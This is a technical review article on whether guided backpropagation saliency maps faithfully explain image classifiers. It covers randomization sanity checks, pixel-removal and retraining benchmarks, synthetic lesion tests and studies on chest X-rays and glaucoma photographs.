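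The graph doesn't quite justify the formula. Both maps are for the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the only path in the graph that could distort the comparison. The practical point doesn't depend on the graph, though, because a result on one task may not hold on another. The averaging is a more serious problem because it makes the test very easy to pass. If a method's maps are identical for ordinary digits but differ for one invented task, the average is not zero and the method passes. Yona and Greenfeld admit that such a weak requirement may not separate good methods from bad ones.

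The experiments used tasks designed so that the correct map should look different from anything an untrained network would produce. In the first, about half the MNIST digits had their bottom half deleted, and a network was trained to tell these damaged digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, the trained network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from the untrained network's.

In the second experiment, each digit appeared with a rectangle, an empty circle or no added shape. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and another learned to identify the digit. Both reached an accuracy of 0.99 on new pictures. For the same picture, the first network's guided backpropagation map highlighted the added shape, while the second network's map highlighted the digit.

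The third used pairs of small photographs from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, placed in random positions. One photograph came from five target classes, including espresso and banana, and the other from five classes that the network had to ignore, including baboon and payphone. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was retrained to classify the target photograph and reached an accuracy of about 0.77, compared with 0.2 for guessing. In the published example, its guided backpropagation map marked only the espresso, while the maps from the same network before retraining and from a random network covered both photographs.

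### What the invented tasks leave untested

An edge detector would have marked both photographs, so these results contradict the textbook's description. The evidence is example pictures without scores, but the effect is easy to see because half the image disappears from the map.

But the effect doesn't require any information about the class. When the network is retrained on a task where baboons and payphones are irrelevant, the units that respond to them may become inactive. The baboon would then fade from the guided map for every class.

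The experiments also compare whole networks, so a difference in the early layers alone could explain the results. To test the later layers, Yona and Greenfeld could have kept the early layers of the espresso network and randomized the rest. To test sensitivity to the class, they could have drawn a "banana" map of the espresso picture. They did neither, and drew maps only for the predicted or the true label.

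The results are still of some use to a hospital. Suppose one pneumonia classifier relies on the lungs and another on a metal marker at the edge of the film. If the first has learned to ignore the marker, its guided map may leave the marker out, and a developer who compares the two maps could notice the difference.

Part of the problem that Yona and Greenfeld set out to explain may not exist. For ordinary digits, they rely on the 2018 finding that trained and random networks give nearly the same guided map, and the bug in the original code may have exaggerated that similarity. Later summaries have also caused confusion. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both failed the original tests and pass the new one, but the gradient had passed the original tests.

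### What random upper layers leave in place

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests, both run on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). In the cascade test, which randomizes layers from the output down, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. But it did substantially better than those three methods in an occlusion test, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell.

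They attribute the failures mainly to the cascade, because it leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. The partly randomized network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers with their learned weights and g is the random layers above. If φ doesn't respond to some part of the image, g can't respond to it either, whatever its weights. A faithful map should therefore leave that part blank both before and after randomization. In their LRP maps from VGG-16, the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed blank after all the layers above layer 12 were randomized, while the outline of a fish stayed visible.

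This argument applies to guided backpropagation too, but it only explains why blank areas stay blank. Suppose the lower layers respond to a shadow in the lung and to the edge of the heart, but not to the black background. Randomizing the upper layers can't make the background matter, but it can make the heart's edge count for more than the shadow, and a faithful map of the decision should then change.

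Their second argument concerns strong activations. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives some large values and some small ones, and every large value is at least K times as big as every small one. The unit's weights are random with mean zero. If the large values together make a positive contribution, the probability that the small values together contribute at least as much is at most

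P = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(number of small values / number of large values).

With 10 large values, 40 small ones and K = 5, γ is 2 and P is about 12%. With K = 20, P falls to about 3%. So the places that activate the lower layers most will usually dominate the random layers too. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them rather low.

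To get from activations to maps, they also require that an input that contributes more to a unit receive a larger score. They prove this for the gradient multiplied by the input, for a form of LRP, and for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Guided backpropagation doesn't have this property. Suppose a unit receives the values 10 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and 2. The contributions are 5 and 2, but the guided rule sends back signals in proportion to the weights, so the second input gets four times the score of the first despite contributing less. The rule takes into account whether a unit was active but not how strongly. The theorem therefore can't explain why guided maps survive cascading randomization.

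An experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They started the backward pass in a trained VGG-16 from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of a layer's nonzero activations. The resulting maps differed when the pass started in a low layer, but the difference shrank to zero in the higher layers, so large activations were not needed to produce the usual map.

The third argument concerns networks with skip connections. Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated with their original values, because the skip connection carried the signal around that layer. A saliency map that hardly changes is then correct, because the network still behaves much as it did before.

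This is a good objection to randomizing one layer at a time, but it is less convincing for the cascade, which begins with the output layer. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that randomizing that layer alone reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to about 0.001, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

The occlusion results don't settle the conflict in favour of guided backpropagation either. Blurring an even patch of sky changes almost nothing, while blurring a patch full of edges removes a lot of detail. A map that marks edges therefore has an advantage in this version of the test, whichever class it is meant to explain. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, so it doesn't show how large that advantage is. EfficientNet-B0 uses Swish instead of ReLU, so it is also unclear what the guided rule did in that network.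 Binder and colleagues call occlusion an imperfect criterion because it produces partly implausible images.

### Similarity scores that reward noise

The cascade counts low similarity between two maps as success, and noise is an easy way to get it. For matching windows A and B of two maps, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, the version of SSIM that Binder and colleagues analyse is

SSIM = (2μ_A·μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

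C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance is positive if bright pixels in one window tend to match bright pixels in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the means are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance. If both variances are 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009, the second factor is 0.51 for a covariance of 0.02 but only 0.01 for a covariance of zero.

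Rank correlation and mean squared difference have the same weakness. If two unrelated maps both average zero and have a mean square of 1, their mean squared difference is 1 + 1 = 2. In the experiments, the gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2. Binder and colleagues suspect that noise caused these scores, but a map that responded fully to the weights could also score 2.

Whether a method passes a randomization test can depend on the choice of score. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a network for medical images, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomization, which suggests a clear failure. The overlap between the top 10% of image patches before and after was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which suggests a pass. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places.

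The objection about noise matters less for guided backpropagation than for the gradient, because noise can make two maps look less alike but not more alike. Noise could therefore account for the gradient's success in the cascade, but not for guided backpropagation's failure. Binder and colleagues recommend using the score only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They accept the original premise that changing the model's parameters should change the explanation.

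### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways. To reduce noise, their smooth version adds slight random disturbances to 50 copies of the image and averages the resulting maps before the comparison. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this made the gradient maps from before and after randomization more alike, as Binder and colleagues would predict, but barely changed the results for guided maps. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

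Their efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i,

where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels have nearly the same value and high if the values are spread over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after all weights have become random:

score = (H_random − H_trained)/H_trained.

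The reasoning is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its maps should be more complex. By this score, guided backpropagation ranks above the gradient and above SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. This reverses the order reported in 2018.

The entropy-based score is weak support for guided backpropagation, because entropy ignores where the values are. A map of eight pixels, six with the value 0 and two with the value 1, has an entropy of 0.56. If randomization moves the two bright pixels to the opposite corner, the entropy stays the same and the score is zero, even though the map now marks a different place. If randomization instead produces a map with two pixels each at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 1.5.

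This may raise the scores of guided maps. A random network's guided map contains more of the photograph than the trained network's, so its values are probably spread more widely. Guided backpropagation would then score higher for recovering the image. Hedström and colleagues didn't test this.

Hedström and colleagues included maps of random numbers as a control. These maps ranked lower in the efficient version than in the original test, but in some settings they still beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP. The team also rated the tests' reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original test and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, with the repaired versions usually somewhat ahead.

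The order of randomization made a clearer difference. Binder and colleagues had suggested starting from the first layer, because this destroys the strong activations at their source. When Hedström and colleagues did so, every method's maps changed more quickly, including the guided maps, which had seemed almost unaffected by the usual order. This agrees with the experiments on the partly trained VGG-16, where the early filters shaped the guided map. However, only the usual order can test whether the later layers influence the map.

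Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested passes the binary test, since every map changed to some degree. For guided backpropagation, this shows that the map depends on the network as a whole, but it could still hardly depend on the layers where the network turns patterns into a diagnosis.

### Maps as information instead of scores

Zheng and colleagues accept that guided maps hardly change when the upper layers are randomized, but don't consider this a defect. They interpret the map as showing which information from the image the network uses, and don't treat its values as importance scores. Random upper layers pass the backward signal down about as well as learned ones, so the same information reaches the map.

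They deleted weights in VGG-16, instead of randomizing them, to show that the maps can respond to the upper layers. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps then lost much of their content, so some changes to the upper layers do alter guided maps. But deleting nearly all the connections mainly tests whether any signal gets through, whereas the critics objected that random weights produce the same map as learned ones.

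Their more original idea was to feed the maps back into the network. If a map contains the information that the network uses, the network should be able to reach the same decision from the map alone. They rescaled guided maps to the range of ordinary pixel values and gave them to a ResNet-18 that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection with an accuracy of 92.47%. Let a_i be the contribution of feature i in the last layer to the decision on the original image, and b_i its contribution when the network sees the map. Their score is

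S = 1 − Σ|b_i − a_i| / Σ|a_i|.

If three features contribute 4, 2 and −1 for the image and 3, 2 and −1 for the map, S is 0.86. If the map's contributions are instead 0, −1 and 3, S is −0.57.

The scores formed two groups, one above zero and one below, and the network had classified images in the upper group correctly more often. Zheng and colleagues infer that the maps in the upper group held enough information for the decision, while in the lower group the network also needed context that the map had lost. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the original image, the link with accuracy was weak. One reason they give is that this procedure discards pixels with negative values, which also carry information in a guided map.

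Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on backdoored networks, which an attacker has trained to give a chosen label whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. All four attacks worked more than 99% of the time. The maps of images with triggers scored above zero for BadNet and Dynamic, but below zero for InputAware, whose trigger works only in its own image, and WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. They conclude that some triggers are sufficient by themselves, while others depend on the rest of the picture.

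These experiments show that guided maps often preserve enough of an image for the network to respond in a similar way, but not that the maps pick out the features the network relied on. Feeding back the original photograph would give a perfect score of 1 without explaining the network's response. A map that redraws every outline could also score well, and it would include a trigger with sharp edges whether or not the network relied on it. Low scores are ambiguous too, because the network was not trained on such maps and may fail on them for that reason alone.

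Two useful controls would have been the output of an edge detector and a guided map made for the wrong class. If the network recovered "cat" from the "ship" map of a cat photograph as reliably as from the "cat" map, the map would carry information about the photograph but none about the class it was supposed to explain. This result is likely because guided maps change so little with the class, but Zheng and colleagues don't report the experiment.

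In one case study by Zheng and colleagues, VGG-16 had labelled a photograph of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, as a "tub". They drew a series of maps, starting the backward pass from the activations of higher and higher layers. Colour and background gradually faded, while a drain and a human figure became prominent, and they concluded that features related to tubs had caused the error. They may be right, but these maps start from all the activations in a layer, so no class enters the calculation. The connection between the drain and the label "tub" comes from a viewer who already knows the network's output.

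So the reinterpretation supports a claim about what the network's layers passed on, such as the outline of the heart and a shadow in the lung, but not the claim that the shadow is why the network predicted "pneumonia".

### What the objections leave standing

Researchers still use the tests, with adjustments. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists parameter randomization and its variants as measures of fidelity. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes parameters from the top layer down, from the bottom layer up, and in single layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues but keeps the top-down order as a complementary check. It reports that maps from a variant of LRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized.

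These objections rule out calling guided backpropagation a mere edge detector or using small differences in SSIM to rank it against other methods, but they don't explain away its insensitivity to the later layers. The strongest reason to take that insensitivity seriously is that experiments that changed the class being explained found almost the same guided maps. Those experiments didn't randomize anything, so arguments about implausible networks or leftover activations don't apply to them.

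Such experiments also avoid the confounding that Yona and Greenfeld describe, provided the picture contains two objects that the network can recognize, as in the viewer study by Selvaraju and colleagues.

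## Whether the maps mark what the model used

The randomization tests compare maps from different networks, so they don't show whether the pixels marked in one map influenced that network's answer. If a map marks a shadow in the left lung, the radiologist needs to know whether the network would have answered differently without the shadow. Researchers try to find this out with removal tests, in which they delete the marked pixels. They also test maps on artificial images in which only certain known pixels contain information about the label.

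### Removing the marked pixels

A basic removal test works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for an image and rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace a fraction at the top of the ranking, such as 10%, with a neutral value, often the average colour.
3. Run the altered image through the network and record how far the class score or the accuracy falls.
4. Repeat with larger fractions, and do the same with a random ranking for comparison.

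If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Binder and colleagues ran an occlusion test of this kind, using blurred patches instead of a neutral colour.

The altered images are unnatural, and a network that has only seen intact photographs may fail on a picture full of grey holes even if the holes cover nothing important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, which fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

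ROAR (remove and retrain), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, alters every image in both the training and test sets, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A good map should lead to a large fall in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting because retraining gives slightly different results each time.

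They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

### Guided backpropagation in the retraining test

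The full benchmark used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). The table gives percentage accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, so a lower number means a better ranking.

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
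| Gradient map | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Guided maps of noisy copies, squared and averaged | 15.53 | 5.21 | 24.95 |

Guided backpropagation mostly did worse than a random ranking of pixels, and it did worse than an edge filter that ignores the network. The paper describes it as worse than random at every fraction of pixels removed, but in the reported results it beat the random ranking on all three datasets when only 10% were removed (on Birdsnap, 58.47% against 60.11%, where lower is better). It fell behind from 30% onwards.

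Accuracy on Birdsnap was higher with nine tenths of the pixels removed (59.76%) than with half removed (55.47%). A likely reason is that the ranking used signed values. In the three-pixel network's guided map, (1, 0, −1), a signed ranking removes the first pixel first and the third pixel last, although both have the same magnitude. In a full-sized map, strong negative values also tend to lie along edges, so the remaining 10% of pixels may be enough to show a bird's outline.

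Squaring the values before ranking removes their signs. With 90% of the pixels removed, this improved guided backpropagation's result by about 8 percentage points, and Hooker and colleagues report that all three basic methods then did slightly better than the random ranking. Part of the poor result therefore comes from ranking pixels by signed values. A viewer who sees only absolute values would see a somewhat better ranking than the one in the table.

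The last row of the table, which is harder to explain, shows that averaging the squared guided maps of 15 noisy copies of an image gave one of the best rankings in the study. On Birdsnap, it was jointly best with a closely related method. Hooker and colleagues observed that the pixels removed using such maps seemed to cover whole objects, while those removed using the basic maps were spread across the picture. So guided maps contain information about where the object is, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation experiments had suggested. But standard software does not return this averaged map.

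### What retraining can't settle

Retraining can underrate maps that mark outlines. The replaced pixels all have the same colour, so the new network can detect where they were. If a map marks the outline of a bird, replacing those pixels leaves a grey outline that the new network can learn to recognize. Accuracy then stays high even though the removed pixels were informative.

The arrangement of the removed pixels also matters because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing block. In a retraining test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels in the order guided backpropagation ranked them caused no loss of accuracy until 70% were gone. Two other methods did equally badly, while Grad-CAM was among the best. The paper suggests that smooth maps may have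 an advantage, and smoothing the map from its own method raised that method's result to about Grad-CAM's level. However, the scattering of removed pixels doesn't explain why guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking, which also removes scattered pixels.

The most important limitation of ROAR is that it tests a new network. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a metal marker at the edge of the film, and a faithful map highlights it. ROAR deletes the marker from every X-ray and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the lungs and is just as accurate. The map then fails the test even though it was right about the original classifier. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information that the rest of the image cannot replace, which is only part of what the radiologist wants to know.

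### How the replacement value changes the result

If researchers skip the retraining, the result can depend on what they put in place of the removed pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed this on breast MRI scans but did not test guided backpropagation. Their classifier labelled each scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. It was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should use information from the others.

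The test removed patches in order of importance and recorded the network's confidence along the way. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against patches removed, so a lower score means confidence fell sooner. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position.

| What replaces a patch | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
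| A value far darker than any scan | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| The scan's own lowest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Nothing: the network skips the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When patches were filled with a very dark value, a random ranking did as well as the saliency maps, probably because the black patches disturbed the network so much that their location hardly mattered. When the network skipped the patches, both saliency methods were clearly better than chance. A hospital that ran only the dark-patch test would have concluded that the maps were useless.

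Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the best methods changed with the replacement. This is less convincing, because the top two methods were within each other's margins of error. The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, and the test set contained 116 scans.

When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, the score with skipped patches worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking. A map that doesn't distinguish between classes is therefore at a disadvantage in a test that tracks the score of one class. Guided maps barely change with the class, so they would probably have the same disadvantage.

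### Shapes with a known location

Researchers can test maps without deleting pixels by building images in which they know which pixels determine the label. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, placed T-shaped and L-shaped figures, like Tetris pieces, on 64×64-pixel backgrounds, which were random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In some versions the network had to tell the shapes apart at fixed positions, and in another the shapes were shifted and rotated. The paper compared 16 methods, including guided backpropagation, against two edge filters, random values and the image itself. One score was the share of the whole map that fell on the shape.

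When the shapes moved around on smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, located the shape better than every saliency method applied to a fully connected network, and nearly did so for a convolutional network. Both networks were at least 99% accurate on this task. The filter had no access to either network, so its high score gives no information about how they worked.

The design explains much of this result, because the noise was smoothed far more heavily than the shapes, which left the shapes with the sharpest borders in the picture. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same reason why edge filters continued to do well on this task, where they matched or beat the paper's own new method. Clark and colleagues also caution that their shapes stood out more than most objects in real images. Most methods did better than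 the baselines in most settings on a stricter score, the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie on the shape.

Clark and colleagues know which pixels carry the label, but not which pixels the network used. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus the brightness of the background, and a second pixel contains only the brightness. A network can subtract the second from the first to get the signal. It then relies on the second pixel, even though that pixel has no connection with the label. The researchers call such a pixel a suppressor variable and count it as an error if a map marks it. A doctor looking for signs of disease would agree with them. A developer who wants to know how the network reached its answer would want the pixel marked, so a faithful map can score worse on this benchmark.

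### Synthetic lesions in brain scans

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, applied the same idea to medical images. They took MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial white spots to each. The spots in each slice were either all compact or all irregular, and a VGG-16 network had to classify the slice by spot type. Since the brains were healthy, only the spots distinguished the classes.

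The score is the precision of the map. If the spots cover n pixels,

precision = (number of the n strongest map pixels that lie on a spot)/n.

For example, if the spots cover 200 pixels and 120 of the 200 strongest map pixels lie on them, the precision is 0.6. The study used absolute values, which avoids the problem with signs in the retraining test. It included two edge filters and an untrained network as baselines.

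Oliveira and colleagues took networks trained either on ImageNet photographs or to tell male from female brains in MRI slices, and retrained different numbers of layers to recognize the spots. The networks first trained on photographs were more accurate, but their guided maps were somewhat worse and contained more of the surrounding anatomy than those of networks first trained on brain scans. This fits the earlier finding that guided maps depend strongly on the early filters, which may still reflect the images a network was first trained on.

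Most of the retrained networks were more than 90% accurate, but with every method the precision of individual maps ranged from very good to very poor. A radiologist sees one map for one patient, and a good average would not ensure that this map is precise. However, a network may need only one spot to classify an image, and a map that faithfully showed this would score lower for leaving out the other spots.

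### A sharp lesion and a diffuse one

A map can score well by accident in the tests with shapes and spots. In a made-up example with two patients, each scan is a single row of 12 pixels. Pixels 1 to 3 show a rib, and pixels 7 to 10 show a lesion. The lesion has a sharp border in one patient and is a faint haze in the other.

The "map" comes from an edge filter that does not use the classifier. The filter doubles each pixel's value, subtracts the values of its two neighbours, and replaces negative results with zero. At each end of the row, it uses the end pixel's own value in place of the missing neighbour's.

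| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp lesion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Edge map | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffuse lesion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Edge map | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the sharp lesion, 8 out of the map's total of 10 falls on the lesion, a share of 0.8. For the diffuse lesion, the share is 1 out of 3, or 0.33. A map that coloured every pixel equally would also score 0.33, because the diffuse lesion covers 4 of the 12 pixels. The strongest mark in the diffuse lesion's map is on the rib.

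Suppose the classifier averages pixels 7 to 10 and reports a lesion if the average is above 2.4. It finds both lesions, with averages of 6 and 2.75. The edge map looks like a good explanation for the first patient and a bad one for the second, although the classifier used all four pixels equally both times. If the classifier relied on the rib instead, the edge maps and their scores would not change.

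The trained filters and active units also shape guided maps, so they are not purely edge maps. But to the extent that they reproduce edges, a benchmark of lesions with sharp edges will make them look better than they are. A fairer benchmark would include diffuse lesions and report an edge filter's score alongside each method's.

### Questions about one object among several

Guided backpropagation did better in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. In this benchmark, the network receives a computer-generated picture of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" One object is enough to answer 39,761 of the questions, and the network answered 98.2% of these correctly.

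The main score is again the share of the map that falls on the right object. Guided backpropagation averaged 0.58, compared with 0.85 for LRP and 0.71 for integrated gradients. It scored 0.76 on questions about large objects. The paper lists it among the methods that do remarkably well for a single backward pass. All these scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the benchmark itself to choose the best variant of each method and the best way of combining the colour channels.

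An edge filter couldn't have produced this result, because it has no access to the question and would mark all the objects. At most 73% of the guided maps' total fell on objects of any kind, which leaves no more than about 15% for objects the question didn't ask about. The other 27% or more fell on the background, which contained no information.

When a model answers questions about images, its guided map can change with the question, even though guided maps barely change with the class. A new question is a new input and can activate different units, whereas choosing another class alters only the backward pass. An ordinary X-ray classifier receives only the image, so a radiologist who requests a map for a second diagnosis gets nearly the same map.

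The benchmarks also give conflicting results for other methods. Grad-CAM was among the worst methods on these scenes, but among the best in the breast MRI study and in the retraining test on CIFAR-10. Sarpong and Commey note that published evaluations reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, even on the same benchmarks. A good score is therefore evidence mainly of how a method performs on networks and images like those in the test.

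### Planted shortcuts

A developer may also want a map to reveal that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues studied this in two later papers, from 2020 and 2022, by training networks on images with a planted shortcut. Both papers tested guided backpropagation.

In the 2020 study, the background of a photograph indicated its class, and the methods tested could reveal that the network used the background. But guided backpropagation and similar methods did not help identify a network whose higher layers had been damaged, for the reasons the randomization tests had already shown.

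The 2022 study made the task more realistic by assuming that the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. The planted signals included a visible tag and a blurred background. The methods were ineffective under this assumption, especially for the blur. They also raised false alarms, producing maps that suggested the network relied on a shortcut when it didn't.

One would expect both kinds of error from a map that redraws edges. A tag consists of sharp letters, so the map is likely to mark it whether or not the network uses it. A blur removes edges, so the map has little to mark. A developer who finds the tag highlighted can cover it and see whether the prediction changes, but nothing in the map would prompt the same check for a blur.

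## What studies on medical images found

A radiologist can outline pneumonia on a scan but can't identify the pixels a network used to detect it. Studies of guided backpropagation on patients' scans have therefore asked narrower questions: whether the map depends on the trained network, whether it stays similar when researchers retrain the network, and whether it matches what experts mark. The results don't always agree, even within one study.

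### Chest X-rays and randomized weights

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. The first has 10,675 images, some of which show a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), with exact outlines of the affected area. The second has 14,863 images, some of which show pneumonia, with boxes around it. For each disease, the team fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained Inception v3 network on the X-rays. Adebayo was a co-author and helped write the code for the randomization test.

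The test randomized the network's layers cumulatively, starting from the output layer, and used SSIM to measure how similar the maps remained. For a threshold, the team took the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps of different X-rays, all made with the trained network. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps of the same X-ray before and after full randomization was below that average. The table shows five of the methods. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them using integrated gradients.

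| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM | Threshold | Pneumonia: SSIM | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |

Guided backpropagation passed for both diseases, while the gradient map failed for pneumothorax. This apparent reversal of the 2018 ImageNet result depends on tiny differences in the pneumothorax results, where guided backpropagation passed by 0.004 and the gradient map failed by 0.011. If the 50 pairs varied as much as the reported standard deviation of 0.076 suggests, the threshold for guided backpropagation is uncertain by about 0.011. Guided backpropagation passed much more clearly for pneumonia, by 0.065.

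Each method also has its own threshold. The gradient map failed despite having a lower SSIM than the guided map, because gradient maps of different patients have even less in common. Ribs and hearts lie in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a method that reproduces them will probably produce similar maps for different patients. This raises the method's threshold and makes the test easier to pass.

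The point at which the guided maps changed is more informative than a summary table that lists only "pass". Arun and colleagues report that the maps' SSIM stayed above the threshold until the last step, when the lowest layer was also randomized. Until then, maps of the same X-ray from the trained and partly randomized networks were more alike than maps of two different patients. This agrees with the corrected ImageNet results, in which guided maps survived randomization of the higher layers but not of the lower ones.

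### Glaucoma networks trained on wrong labels

A study of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, used both randomization tests and got opposite results for guided backpropagation. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, used 739 photographs of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They trained five networks of each of four types (VGG19, ResNet50, Inception v3 and Xception) and tested them on 148 images, and the networks classified between 87% and 97% of these correctly. The study began with nine saliency methods and kept seven for its main comparisons.

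Glaucoma gradually widens a hollow in the optic disc, so specialists have no single lesion to outline. Sigut and colleagues therefore divided the disc into six sectors and counted everything outside it as a seventh. In each saliency map, they kept only the pixels with at least 75% of the map's highest value, and scored each sector by the share of those pixels it contained. With 148 images and seven sectors, each combination of network and method produced a list of 1,036 scores. They compared pairs of lists by computing their rank correlation.

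After all the weights had been randomized, the correlation with the original scores was at most about 0.25 in absolute value for every method, so guided backpropagation passed this test. For the label test, the team changed the labels of half the training images and retrained the networks. With ResNet50 and Xception, two methods then had median correlations near or above 0.50: guided backpropagation, whose median reached 0.75, and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. The team dropped both and noted that guided backpropagation had also failed the original tests.

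Sigut and colleagues don't explain why the method passed one test and failed the other, but their training procedure suggests a reason. All the networks started from ImageNet weights and were then trained in very small steps. Randomizing the weights destroys the early filters, which the guided map mostly depends on. Retraining on wrong labels probably leaves these filters close to their ImageNet state, so the map changes little. In the label test by Adebayo and colleagues, the small networks had to learn their filters from data with shuffled labels, and their guided maps visibly changed. If this explanation is right, the glaucoma result is more relevant to hospitals, because developers of medical networks often start from ImageNet weights.

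The figure of 0.75 has two weaknesses. First, from its description, the study seems to have reversed half of the labels, which in a two-class problem removes any connection between picture and label, but it gives no accuracy for the retrained networks that would confirm this. If it instead redrew half of the labels at random, about three quarters would still be correct. Second, the sector scores are coarse, so two maps that place most of their strong pixels outside the disc in every photograph correlate well even if they mark different pixels there.

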